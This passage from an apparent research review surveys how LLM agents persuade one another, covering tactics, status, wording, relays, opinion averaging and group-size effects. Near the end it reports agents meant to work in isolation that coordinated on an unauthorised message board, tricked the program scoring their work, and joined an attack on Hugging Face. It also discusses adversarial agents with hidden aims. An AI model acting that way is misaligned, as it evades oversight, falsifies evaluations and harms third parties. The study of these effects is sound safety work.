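Ko and colleagues tested the effect of argument length by lengthening a single adversarial peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On BBQ, the accuracy of a representative running on Qwen2.5 7B fell by about 3 to 4 percentage points in every category. With Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy barely changed on ambiguous questions but fell by about 10 points on disambiguated ones, where the story contained the answer.

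They compare this to human groups, in which people who talk more tend to gain influence. But a longer argument can contain more claims, and some of the adversaries' instructions allowed them to invent sources. The representative may have responded to the additional false evidence rather than to the length.

Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit for both agents at once, so neither could gain much by writing more than the other. For most models, the weighted override rate was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Longer arguments therefore don't seem to help the liar consistently when the honest agent can write just as much.

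Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tried to separate length from content. They studied reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text before they answer. A persuader defended a wrong answer to a question that the listener had answered correctly. When the message included the persuader's thinking, the share of listeners that adopted the wrong answer rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

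The benefit of thinking came mostly from showing it to the listener. Thinking did not reliably improve the argument itself. When persuaders thought before writing but kept the thinking private, their success changed by −8.7 points for Gemini-2.5-flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thinking in messages from Hunyuan-7B to Qwen2.5-7B with padding, random tokens or repetitions of the conclusion. They matched the length of these replacements to that of the thinking, which averaged 362 tokens.

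| Added to the argument | Listeners that adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding was almost as effective as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion was more effective. Further tests partly separate these two effects. Twenty tokens of padding hardly helped (47.0%), but 20 tokens restating the conclusion raised the rate to 62.3%, close to the rate for the full thinking. A single restatement surrounded by padding reached about 73%, and ten restatements in a text of the same length did no better. So length and a clear restatement both helped, but repeating the restatement added little.

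The low figure for another model's thinking shows that content still mattered. That thinking came from Gemini-2.5-flash, a much stronger model, which was told to defend a false answer. Its thinking may well have included an acknowledgment that the answer was false, which would give the listener a reason to keep its own answer.

All of these substitutions involved one pair of small models, and the effect of padding may not carry over to others. When Hao and colleagues added generic text to a wrong answer, GPT-4o became more likely to follow it but DeepSeek-V4-Flash became less likely to. Hundreds of blank tokens are also an unusual input and may disrupt a small model's recall of the right answer, which would look like persuasion. Adding the same padding to a message without any argument would test this.

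### Appeals to credibility, logic and emotion

To test style, Ko and colleagues told three adversarial peers to present themselves as trusted experts, to argue from logic and evidence, or to stir emotion. They compared each style with the adversaries' default messages.

| Questions | Representative on Qwen2.5 7B | Representative on Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Academic (MMLU-Pro) | No added harm | Credibility and logic lowered accuracy in every subject group |
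| Ambiguous (BBQ) | No added harm | All three styles lowered accuracy, by up to 7 points |
| Disambiguated (BBQ) | No added harm | No effect |

On some BBQ questions, the 7B model even became slightly more accurate when the adversaries used one of these styles. Ko and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up social cues better and are therefore easier to manipulate with them. That is possible, but the adversaries' default instructions already asked for persuasive reasoning, and some asked for an authoritative tone or permitted "fake authority". Where a style had no effect, the default messages used as the baseline may already have contained much of it.

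On the 14B model, style worked only on ambiguous BBQ questions and length only on disambiguated ones. This may be partly because Ko and colleagues tested length with one adversary and style with three. On ambiguous questions, representatives mostly ignored a lone adversary however it argued, so a longer argument had little chance to work. The difference in the number of adversaries doesn't explain why style failed on disambiguated questions, where a change of tone may not be enough to outweigh a fact in the story.

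Ju and colleagues compared a wider range of tactics. In their main test, a model tried to convince a copy of itself of a false statement, for example that a German writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich. The table gives the success rates of seven of the eleven tactics across 1,919 such statements.

| Instruction to the persuader | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
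| No tactic | 29.0% | 44.4% | 68.1% |
| Fluency | 40.8% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| Repetition | 26.0% | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Scarcity | 41.6% | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Authority | 32.9% | 42.1% | 61.5% |
| Argument quality | 31.5% | 41.1% | 64.6% |
| Conformity | 20.8% | 43.0% | 71.1% |
| Flattery | 20.8% | 34.1% | 65.5% |

The fluency tactic draws on a finding from psychology that people more readily believe statements that are easy to read. It was the only tactic in the table that raised the success rate by at least 8 points on all three models. It also worked best on GPT-4o, where it succeeded on 15 to 35% of statements depending on the subject, compared with 11 to 24% without a tactic. Flattery lowered the success rate on all four models. An appeal to authority raised it on LLaMA but lowered it on Qwen and Falcon.

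Asking the persuader for high-quality arguments helped only on LLaMA. Perhaps good arguments for a false statement are hard to find, and a persuader that looks for them produces arguments that are easier to refute.

The most effective tactic could also vary between claims for the same model. GPT-4o accepted the false claim about the German writer after an appeal to authority but not after a long list of arguments. The reverse was true for a false claim that a British artists' society used Thai as its official language.

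Persuaders often didn't choose the tactics that worked. Ju and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the messages that models wrote without instructions. Flattery was the most common tactic on both Qwen (26%) and Falcon (29%). They then trained the three open models on 3,000 statements to prefer tactics that had succeeded. Without instructions, the trained models' success rate rose by only 1.3 points on LLaMA and 1.6 on Falcon, and fell by 3.6 on Qwen. This is weak support for their claim that models can learn to pick the right tactic for each case.

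Some of the measured persuasion may also be shallow. In a related experiment where different models tried to persuade one another, success fell clearly when the researchers reworded the question to the listener. A listener that repeats a false claim only in the persuader's wording might abandon it during a discussion. The main test also used the same model on both sides, so a high rate could mean that the model persuades well or that it is easily persuaded.

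### High- and low-status speakers

A speaker can also have authority without claiming it. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) gave pairs of agents jobs of unequal rank, such as school principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent then tried to persuade the other over 10 to 15 turns, and GPT-5 judged from the conversation whether the attempt had succeeded.

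| Model | Low-status persuader | High-status persuader | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |

High-status persuaders did better on every model, but some of the differences are small. Vijjini and colleagues report an advantage of 5.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B in this comparison and 4.7 in a separate comparison of model sizes, so a difference of a point or two between models means little. On the two smallest models, the advantage shrank slightly as conversations went on. On Qwen, for example, it fell from 5.9 points after five turns to 5.1 after fifteen. On GPT-5 it hardly changed.

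The design also gave the listener the lower status whenever the persuader had the higher one. The advantage could therefore come from the persuader's authority or from the listener playing a deferential role, just as the jurors in Ersoz's experiment may have been playing stubborn ones. The judge could also have inflated the advantage if it counted politeness toward a superior as agreement. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts in only about four out of five cases.

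An instruction to avoid authority bias stopped almost all persuasion of GPT-5, not just the part due to status. The difference between the two success rates fell from 2.5 points to 0.2, and the rates themselves fell to 1.6% and 1.8%. In a real group, an agent like that would also ignore colleagues who were right.

Batra and colleagues found that a professor's title mattered little on two of their three models, and less than a track record on all three. Status had a larger effect here, possibly because the conversations were longer and both agents were given a role.

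### The same message in different words

In most of these tests, a persuader that changed its style could also change its claims. An agent posing as an expert may invent a credential, and one arguing from logic may invent a statistic. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the wording and found no effect on how much other agents trusted the speaker.

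The experiment used Werewolf, a party game in which two of seven players are secretly werewolves. The players talk and vote someone out each day, and the werewolves attack someone each night. Every player also rated the others' reliability from 1 to 10. All players ran on the same DeepSeek model. Before speaking, each player selected the content of its message in a fixed format, such as a recommendation that player 2 vote against player 1 for a certain reason, and then put it into words.

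The replay design had three steps:

1. Li and colleagues played 30 games and saved the state of each game at the start of every day.
2. They replayed each day many times, with each living player in turn as the speaker under study. A rewriter changed that player's wording, and automatic checks confirmed that the claims, targets and reasons stayed the same. All replays shared the same events up to the first rewritten message.
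3. They compared each replay with the original day and with control replays in which nobody's wording changed.

In the control replays, which kept the wording unchanged, 14 to 16% of the other players' votes differed from those on the original day. Without these controls, such differences would have looked like an effect of the wording.

The rewriter varied vocabulary by producing a version with simpler, more repetitive language, a neutral paraphrase, and a version with rarer, more varied words. Human readers could tell the simpler version from the more varied one in every pair they saw.

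| Comparison | Votes changed | Night actions changed | Average change in trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control against the original day | 14.2% | 9.3% | 0.62 |
| Simple minus neutral | +4.2 points | +2.7 points | +0.01 |
| Rich minus neutral | +3.9 points | +3.4 points | +0.01 |
| Neutral minus control | −2.1 points | −1.0 points | 0.00 |

The share of votes changed was about 4 points higher with either simple or rich wording than with the neutral paraphrase, partly because the neutral paraphrase happened to fall slightly below the control. Compared with the control, the share was only about 2 points higher for each, which could be chance.

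Li and colleagues also made 15 comparisons. If wording had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still pass the usual 5% threshold more than half the time. After they corrected for this, none of the differences remained significant. A new experiment would have to confirm the effect on votes before anyone relied on it.

Politeness made no clear difference either. The speaker was blunt with everyone, friendly with everyone, friendly only with the players it trusted, or friendly only with those it distrusted. None of these approaches changed the average shift in trust by more than 0.01 points or had a detectable effect on votes. Night actions changed 2.3 points more often when the speaker was always blunt, but this result was not statistically significant after correction. In ordinary games, about 88% of the statements that could have offended someone were blunt,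 and werewolves were about as blunt as everyone else.

The main trust measure records how far each rating moved but not in which direction. Ratings moved by 0.62 points even when nothing changed, so a small shift in one direction could easily go undetected. A separate check found that constant friendliness lowered the speaker's rating among the village players by 0.08 points, before any correction for multiple tests. That is tiny on a ten-point scale, so the conclusion that politeness hardly affects trust still looks sound for this game.

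The null result applies only to rewording that leaves the message intact. The rewriter had to keep the speaker's level of certainty, and the researchers excluded hints and hedged politeness because these would have weakened or obscured the claim. This may explain much of the contrast with Ko and colleagues and with Ju and colleagues, whose persuaders could add credentials, evidence and emphasis. If so, "style" in those experiments was largely content. However, the tasks and models also differ, and Werewolf players have reason to distrust one another from the start. Each replay covered only one day, so the experiment does not show whether small effects of style accumulate in large populations of agents.

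### Whether more capable models are harder to sway

Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models were easier to persuade, and that the persuader's ability mattered less than the listener's. Reasoning also helped listeners resist. On factual questions, turning on a listener's thinking reduced wrong persuasion by 3.4 points on average, and by 10.4 when the persuader showed its own thinking. GPT-4o was the most resistant of the four models that Ju and colleagues tested. In the status experiment, high-status persuaders had a smaller advantage on larger models of the same family. The advantage fell from 6.1 to 1.6 points on Llama and from 4.7 to 1.8 on Qwen.

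Ko and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their 14B model was more sensitive to style than the 7B model, and on disambiguated questions a long argument lowered its accuracy more. More capable models resisted one or two adversaries better, but their accuracy fell more steeply once the adversaries had a majority. De Marzo and colleagues also found that more capable models followed the majority more closely, though in a setting with no arguments or correct answers.

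Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Ko and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in percentage points, which can be larger for a model that is right more often. If a tactic overturns one in ten right answers, a model that was right 30% of the time loses 3 points and one that was right 70% of the time loses 7, though both are equally easy to sway. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem on factual questions by counting only those that the listener had first answered correctly. But a larger share of a weak model's right answers are lucky guesses, which it might change on a second try even without persuasion.

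Ko and colleagues also told the representative to draw on its peers' responses, while Zhao and colleagues told the listener to answer from its own knowledge. A more capable model is probably better at following both instructions, so it would look easier to sway in the first experiment and harder to sway in the second.

A model's size is a poor guide to how easily it is persuaded. LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-3-7B are about equally large, but they accepted false statements from copies of themselves 29%, 44% and 68% of the time when the persuader used no special tactic. Differences in training evidently matter a great deal. Most of the listeners in these experiments were small open models or dated from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5, one of the newest, was persuaded least often in the status experiment, but high-status persuaders still had a small advantage with it.

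## How persuasive language spreads between agents

In most experiments so far, the persuader wrote directly to the agent it was trying to influence. In a larger group, arguments can also spread indirectly. One agent writes an argument, a second repeats it in its own words, and a third reads only the repetition. The second agent is a relay, an agent that repeats or endorses another agent's position without being assigned to persuade. To trace this spread, researchers need an exposure record, a log of which agent saw which message, from whom and by what route.

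### Persuaders in a small social network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, from August 2026, tracks arguments in this way. The researchers placed agents in five networks of 18 to 42 members, copied from who followed whom among real Twitter users. In each run, a persuader in the most-followed position argued for one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections." In half the runs, a second persuader, placed some distance away, argued against it. With four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two repetitions of each combination, there were 4,400 runs of ten rounds each.

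The persuaders acted first in each round. The other agents, the receivers, then read a feed of up to ten posts with replies, and could post, comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing. Likes helped a post rise in other agents' feeds, so a receiver could help spread a message without writing anything. All receivers acted on the same frozen copy of the network, so they could see one another's messages only in the next round.

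After each round, the researchers put a belief probe to every receiver. It asked whether the agent believed the statement and offered seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They recorded the probability $p_k$ that the model gave to each option and combined these into a stance score:

$$b = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{7} (k-1)\,p_k$$

The score runs from 0 (certain disagreement) to 1 (certain agreement). An agent that divides its probability equally between "neutral" and "lean to agree" scores $(0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 4)/6 = 0.58$. If the split shifts to 40% and 60%, the score rises to 0.60, a change too small to show up in most single answers.

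The probe is not fully separate from the discussion, because its prompt included the posts the agent had seen and the agent's own recent actions. A high score may therefore mean only that the model gave the answer those posts suggested. The researchers did not test whether a stance lasted once the posts were removed. The agents' prompts also described their stance in words, and with a single persuader the least favorable description was having no strong opinion. A lone persuader therefore never faced an agent instructed to disagree.

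With one persuader, between 69% and 83% of receivers in the four sparser networks shifted their stance at least 0.10 toward the persuader's, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22% to 52% did. The researchers suggest that messages among peers weakened the persuader's influence there. But they had set each agent's starting stance by its closeness to the persuader, and almost every agent in the densest network was close, so most receivers already agreed at the start and had less room to move.

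Adding an opponent did more than cancel the persuader's influence. On GPT-4o, the share of receivers that ended up against the statement rose from 4.5% to 25.5%. The share of all receivers that started out neutral and then went back and forth was 57.8%, about three times the share with one persuader. Average stances ended near the answer the model gives without any network or assigned stance. There were no runs without a persuader, so some of this movement may be agents drifting from their assigned stance back to the model's usual answer. Drift is a weaker explanation for the runs with one persuader, where average stances generally moved away from the usual answer and toward the persuader.

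### Direct messages and relays

To estimate the influence of each route, the researchers counted how often a receiver saw a persuader's own posts in a round (direct exposure), and how often the persuader's position reached it through another receiver who currently leaned the same way (relayed exposure). They then fitted a linear regression:

$$\Delta b = \alpha + \sum_c \beta_c x_c + \varepsilon$$

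Here $\Delta b$ is the change in the receiver's score that round, $x_c$ is the number of exposures by route $c$, and $\beta_c$ is the change associated with one more exposure by that route when the other counts stay the same. The constant $\alpha$ and the error $\varepsilon$ account for the rest of the change. The table gives $\beta_c$ for runs with two persuaders, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

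| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter, direct | +0.55 | +0.42 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Opponent, direct | −0.69 | −0.55 | −0.37 | −0.50 |
| Supporter, relayed | −0.03 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Opponent, relayed | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.53 |

These effects are very small, but a receiver saw about 50 posts from each persuader over ten rounds. In total, direct exposure to the supporter was associated with a rise of 16 to 26 points, and direct exposure to the opponent with a fall of 22 to 32 points. The opponent's relayed messages were associated with a further fall of only 1.5 to 5.3 points.

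With one persuader, seeing more posts made almost no difference, even though most receivers changed their positions. Perhaps only the first few posts had an effect, or the number of posts varied too little between receivers for the regression to show a difference.

The opponent's direct posts had a larger effect than the supporter's on every model, but there may be no real difference between them. In robustness checks that controlled for the receiver, round, network, topic and the receiver's previous score, the supporter's effect was slightly larger on all four models (0.65 points versus 0.60 on GPT-4o, for example). The researchers mention loss aversion, with warnings outweighing promises, as a possible explanation for the opponent's larger effect. They warn that the topics, the use of negation or a different mix of appeals could also be responsible, and that only experiments with controlled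 messages could tell these explanations apart.

The evidence on relays is also weak. The estimated effect of the opponent's relayed messages was statistically significant in the basic regression, not significant when the researchers controlled for network and topic, and significant again when they added the receiver's previous score. For GPT-4o, the estimate went from −0.17 to −0.02 and then to −0.35. The researchers also didn't assign exposure at random, so receivers that already leaned toward the opponent may have followed like-minded agents and so seen more of its relays. Relays probably have some influence, but a reliable estimate would require hiding relayed posts from randomly chosen receivers.

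### Shared wording and shared belief

A GPT-5-mini classifier labelled the appeals in the agents' messages using Cialdini's six principles. By the second and third rounds, 94.0% of receivers' messages shared a type of appeal with an earlier message from a persuader. Much of this overlap could arise without imitation, because there are only six types and a message can contain several. An appeal to commitment, for example, appeared in 74.7% of persuaders' messages. If a receiver has read three messages from persuaders, and each independently has that chance of containing the appeal, the chance that at least one does is 98%. A receiver's own appeal to commitment would then almost always match an earlier one, even if the receiver had copied nothing. A useful comparison would be how often the same agents make these appeals without having read a persuader's messages.

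Receivers rarely said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal and 0.11% a firmer position, while 12.4% softened a position. Yet in GPT-4o's runs with one persuader, 53.4% of receivers moved at least 0.10 toward the statement and ended up in favor of it. Receivers were not necessarily hiding these changes, since their prompt was to react to their feeds, not to report changes of opinion. The prompt also described their current stance, so it may not have shown that they had once held a different one.

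In two runs on the same network, receivers wrote similar messages but took different stances on whether governments should ban sales of new gasoline cars by 2035. With one persuader, they were strongly in favor by the ninth round, while with two their scores stayed mixed. Most of their messages echoed others and hedged in both runs, so the messages alone would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

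The link between an appeal and success also depended on whether the persuader had an opponent. On the GPT models, persuaders who made themselves likeable succeeded 10 to 13 percentage points more often than others when they were alone, but 3 to 7 points less often when they had an opponent. Topic may explain some of this, since persuaders chose appeals to suit it. Appeals to authority appeared in 81% of messages about technology policy and 7% of those about cultural norms.

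### When agents do not average

Mathematicians had a simple model of spreading opinions long before language models existed. In the version that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent repeatedly moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours':

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $x_j(t)$ is agent $j$'s opinion at time $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to it. Each agent's weights are never negative and add to 1. Suppose an agent is 20% confident in a claim and has two neighbours at 60% and 80%. If it gives half the weight to its own opinion and a quarter to each neighbour's, it moves to 45%.

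An average always lies within the range of the opinions being averaged, so the gap between the most extreme agents can never grow. If influence is balanced across the network, the group's average also stays constant, and the initial opinions determine the result. The weights in the average depend only on who listens to whom, so the wording of a message has no effect.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested these assumptions in October 2026 on eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each test placed a confidence figure in the chat as the model's own earlier answer, showed it another participant's figure, and asked for an updated one. The 45 claims included facts, common myths and open questions. If an agent starts at $x_i$, hears $x_j$ and moves to $x_i'$, the weight that it gave to its peer is

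$$\lambda = \frac{x_i' - x_i}{x_j - x_i}$$

An agent that moves its estimate from 20% to 50% after hearing another agent's estimate of 80% gives that estimate a weight of 0.5. If it drops to 14% instead, the weight is −0.1, which is impossible in any averaging model.

When the two figures differed by at least 30 points, between 5% and 24% of updates moved away from the peer's figure, depending on the model. Agents also often moved outside the range between the two figures. Part of this was the model's own drift, because confidence also changed when Dhayalkar simply asked the model to reconsider. Between 4% and 38% of updates moved outside the range and against this drift. The count of moves away from the peer's figure isn't corrected for drift, so it may include some.

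Small shifts in confidence can add up over many rounds. If each round raises the average by 2 points, a group that starts at 30% confidence reaches 90% after 30 rounds. In real groups of twelve agents, Gemma 3 4B ended with an average confidence of 79% in false claims and Qwen2.5-7B with 73%, while Llama 3.1 8B ended at 14%. Changing the network moved a model's result by at most 11 points.

This seems to conflict with the effect of density in *Belief Cascades*, but that experiment included a persuader, and density also changed the agents' starting stances. Dhayalkar's agents had no persuader and heard from only one neighbour in each round, so the shape of the network had less chance to affect the outcome.

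### The same estimate in four wordings

Dhayalkar also varied how the other participant phrased its estimate. The neutral message contained only the figure. In the assertive message, the participant said it was "certain about this one", and in the hedged message it said it was "just guessing here". A verbose message was about as long as the hedged one but expressed no confidence or doubt.

Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a mathematical rule and applied it to 10,000 simulated agents for 30 rounds to see how these wordings would affect a large population. Only the wording changed between runs, with the same networks, starting opinions and meetings each time. The table gives the population's average confidence at the end.

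| Model | Neutral | Assertive | Hedged | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.6% | 77.7% | 95.8% | 95.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 90.4% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.5% | 29.9% | 60.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3% | 48.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.1% | 48.4% | 53.2% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 35.0% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3% | 41.7% | 46.2% | 52.2% |
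| Gemma 2 9B | 62.6% | 48.0% | 38.9% | 65.5% |

Assertive wording produced the lowest average on six of the eight models. Every agent in a population used the same wording, so this result does not show that confident agents lose arguments to hesitant ones. The averages combine one true claim, two false ones and one uncertain one, so a lower average is neither better nor worse. On most models, the average for verbose wording was much closer to neutral than the average for assertive wording, so length alone does not explain the effect.

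This test varied how certain the speaker sounded, unlike the Werewolf experiment, where wording had no clear effect. Certainty can be a legitimate reason to give an estimate more weight, but oddly, assertive wording often lowered the whole population's estimates.

The populations of 10,000 contained no language models, so these results are extrapolations. Dhayalkar checked the rule against the real groups of twelve agents, where it predicted individual updates better than averaging did, but those groups used only neutral wording. Some effects of wording were too small to detect in a single exchange but grew over 30 rounds, and a small measurement error would grow in the same way. The obvious next test is to vary the wording in real groups, which need not be expensive with twelve agents.

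### Facts that disappear as agents agree

A confidence score leaves out the facts behind an opinion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked those facts in discussions of 710 moral conflicts from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. GPT-5 split each background text into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer of yes or no. After each of three rounds, a language model checked which facts appeared in the agents' messages.

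Before the discussion, the agents together stated nearly all the critical facts. The table shows how many still appeared in at least one agent's message after the third round, when every agent could read the others' messages.

| Model | Moral conflicts | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Repetition alone caused some of the loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 agents that wrote three rounds without reading one another lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in discussion, so most of GPT-4.1's loss came from exchanging messages. A fact missing from the last round may still be in an earlier message, so the loss matters most when an agent or a user sees only the final messages.

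Wan and colleagues also report much larger losses for individual agents, but their measure exaggerates them. It divides the number of facts in both the agent's original set and its new message by the number in either. An agent that starts with four facts, repeats them all and adds four from its peers scores 4/8, or 50%, although it has lost nothing.

The facts that remained were more general than those that were lost. GPT-5 rated the remaining facts 2.73 on a five-point scale of abstraction, compared with 2.33 for the lost ones. It also judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a misleading picture in 64.5% of the moral conflicts and 58.4% of the news issues. A picture can be misleading even when each remaining fact is true, as in the earlier example that omitted supplier A's late deliveries.

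Meanwhile, the agents' answers converged. Wan and colleagues measured this with entropy,

$$H = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log p(\theta)$$

where $p(\theta)$ is the share of agents that give answer $\theta$. For five agents, a three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.67, a four-to-one split 0.50 and a unanimous answer 0. Entropy fell from round to round. The final majority matched the answer that the model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, so here too the model's usual answer seems to have pulled on the group.

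Agreement itself may not cause the loss of facts. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their answers much more diverse but only slightly changed how many facts they retained. Combining different models helped somewhat. On the news issues, a group with GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a group of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. The mixed group still did worse than groups running only on Gemini or Qwen, so its advantage may come from stronger members rather than variety.

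Wan and colleagues tested whether the losses led to wrong decisions, using moral conflicts that a single model judged correctly when given the full background. Groups of agents got 19.2% of them wrong. However, the agents began with partial facts and assigned answers, and they might have done just as badly if they had voted before the discussion.

Groups can repeat a false claim even as they lose true facts. In another test on the news issues, one GPT-4.1 agent received misinformation and argued from it, while the others had accurate but partial facts. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, and 37.4% of the other agents included it in their own conclusions. GPT-4.1 recognised all of these falsehoods when it had the complete article, so the agents that repeated them probably lacked the facts to check them. The groups kept only 19.3% of the critical facts. Wan and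 colleagues compare this with 46.5% without the misinformed agent, but that matches their figure for moral conflicts. Their figure for news is 32.2%, which makes the drop about half as large as their comparison implies.

### Committed minorities

An agent can also spread a choice by repeating it without any argument. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), agents played a naming game. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list to use as a name. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last few rounds but did not know it belonged to a group. Groups of 24 still settled on a single name.

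The researchers then took groups that had agreed on one of two names and added committed agents, which always used the other. The whole group switched if committed agents made up a large enough share of it. Below that threshold, the two names coexisted. In laboratory experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. For the models, it ranged from 2% on Llama 3 70B to a majority, 67%, on Llama 2 70B.

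The 2% threshold is less alarming than it sounds. The Llama 3 groups had 48 members, so 2% was one agent, and it overturned a name the model already tended to abandon. Groups running on Llama 3.1 dropped their weaker name even without any committed agents. The threshold therefore depends as much on the stability of the old convention as on the power of the minority.

Such a preference may not show up in a single agent's first choice. Llama 3.1 agents chose almost equally between the letters Q and M at first, with 50.8% choosing M. By the third round, the agents' different experiences of matching and failing had raised M's share to 56.3%. After their first round, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and switched if it had failed, so a slight lead could grow until everyone used M.

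Committed agents were much less successful in Dhayalkar's simulations. When 10% of the population stayed at 95% confidence in a claim, the final average moved by at most 15 points. On Llama, the share of populations that reached agreement fell from 100% to zero. The tasks plausibly explain the difference. In the naming game, agents lose points if they fail to match their partners, and no letter is better than another. Dhayalkar's agents got no reward for matching, and they judged claims that the models already tended to accept or reject. A committed minority in a deliberation could resemble either case, depending on whether the agents mainly need to agree or to find the correct answer.

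### Larger groups

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026) extended the naming game to populations of very different sizes. Its agents chose between two socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". Running so many agents directly would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history and used these probabilities to simulate the agents.

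Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more came to prefer "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT and Llama populations settled on "his".

Larger populations were also more predictable. In four increasingly large GPT populations that chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and 100%. Chance often decides the outcome in a small group because a few early matches can determine it, but in a large group these chance effects cancel out and a slight preference prevails. Similarly, a coin that lands on heads 51% of the time gives a majority of heads in about 54% of 25-toss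 series and about 98% of 10,001-toss series.

The group size at which the result became certain varied: it was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A test with a dozen agents can therefore miss a bias that appears in larger groups. Shamim Quadir of City St George's, University of London, explains in the university's account that this bias is only a gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values.

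Group size could also change how strongly agents follow a majority. De Marzo and colleagues found that this tendency weakened in larger groups for most models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that it stayed about the same or grew slightly between 20 and 500 agents for Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink. Newer models may keep following the majority as strongly in larger groups, but too few models appear in both kinds of test to be sure.

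### The messages in the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a real case of agents influencing one another at scale. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

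The Cooperative AI Foundation reported that some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue, and that reason gets stronger with each agent that joins. The Check Point experiment suggests that peers' examples can influence agents more than arguments do.

But the agents also had their own reason to join. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they coordinated for days to trick the program that scored their work. Agents with the same task and incentive could have reached similar decisions without persuading one another, although they could hardly have coordinated without the board.

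About 500 of the agents on the board did not join, so reading the board was not enough to recruit an agent. At least one refused outright. It concluded that another agent had probably uploaded harmful files and called this "malicious", according to reasoning quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. A log of what each agent read could show which messages preceded its decision to join or refuse. To find out how many agents would have attacked without contact with others, researchers would need to test agents individually in a closed simulation.

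## When some agents have a hidden aim

The agents that attacked Hugging Face largely worked toward the same result. A group can also include an adversarial agent, which pursues a goal opposed to the group's while writing to the same channel as everyone else. It can do damage with its own vote and by persuading others to change theirs, and experimenters do not always separate the two effects.

An agent with a hidden aim can greatly lower a group's accuracy with its vote alone, even if it changes nobody else's answer. If one of three independent agents always votes for the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, the majority is right only when both of the others are. With honest agents that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 49% of cases, compared with 78.4% when all three are honest. In a group of five, one such vote lowers accuracy from 83.7% to 65.2%. Groups made up of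 copies of one model lose less, because two agents that always agree can outvote the adversary.

### An early measure of persuasive power

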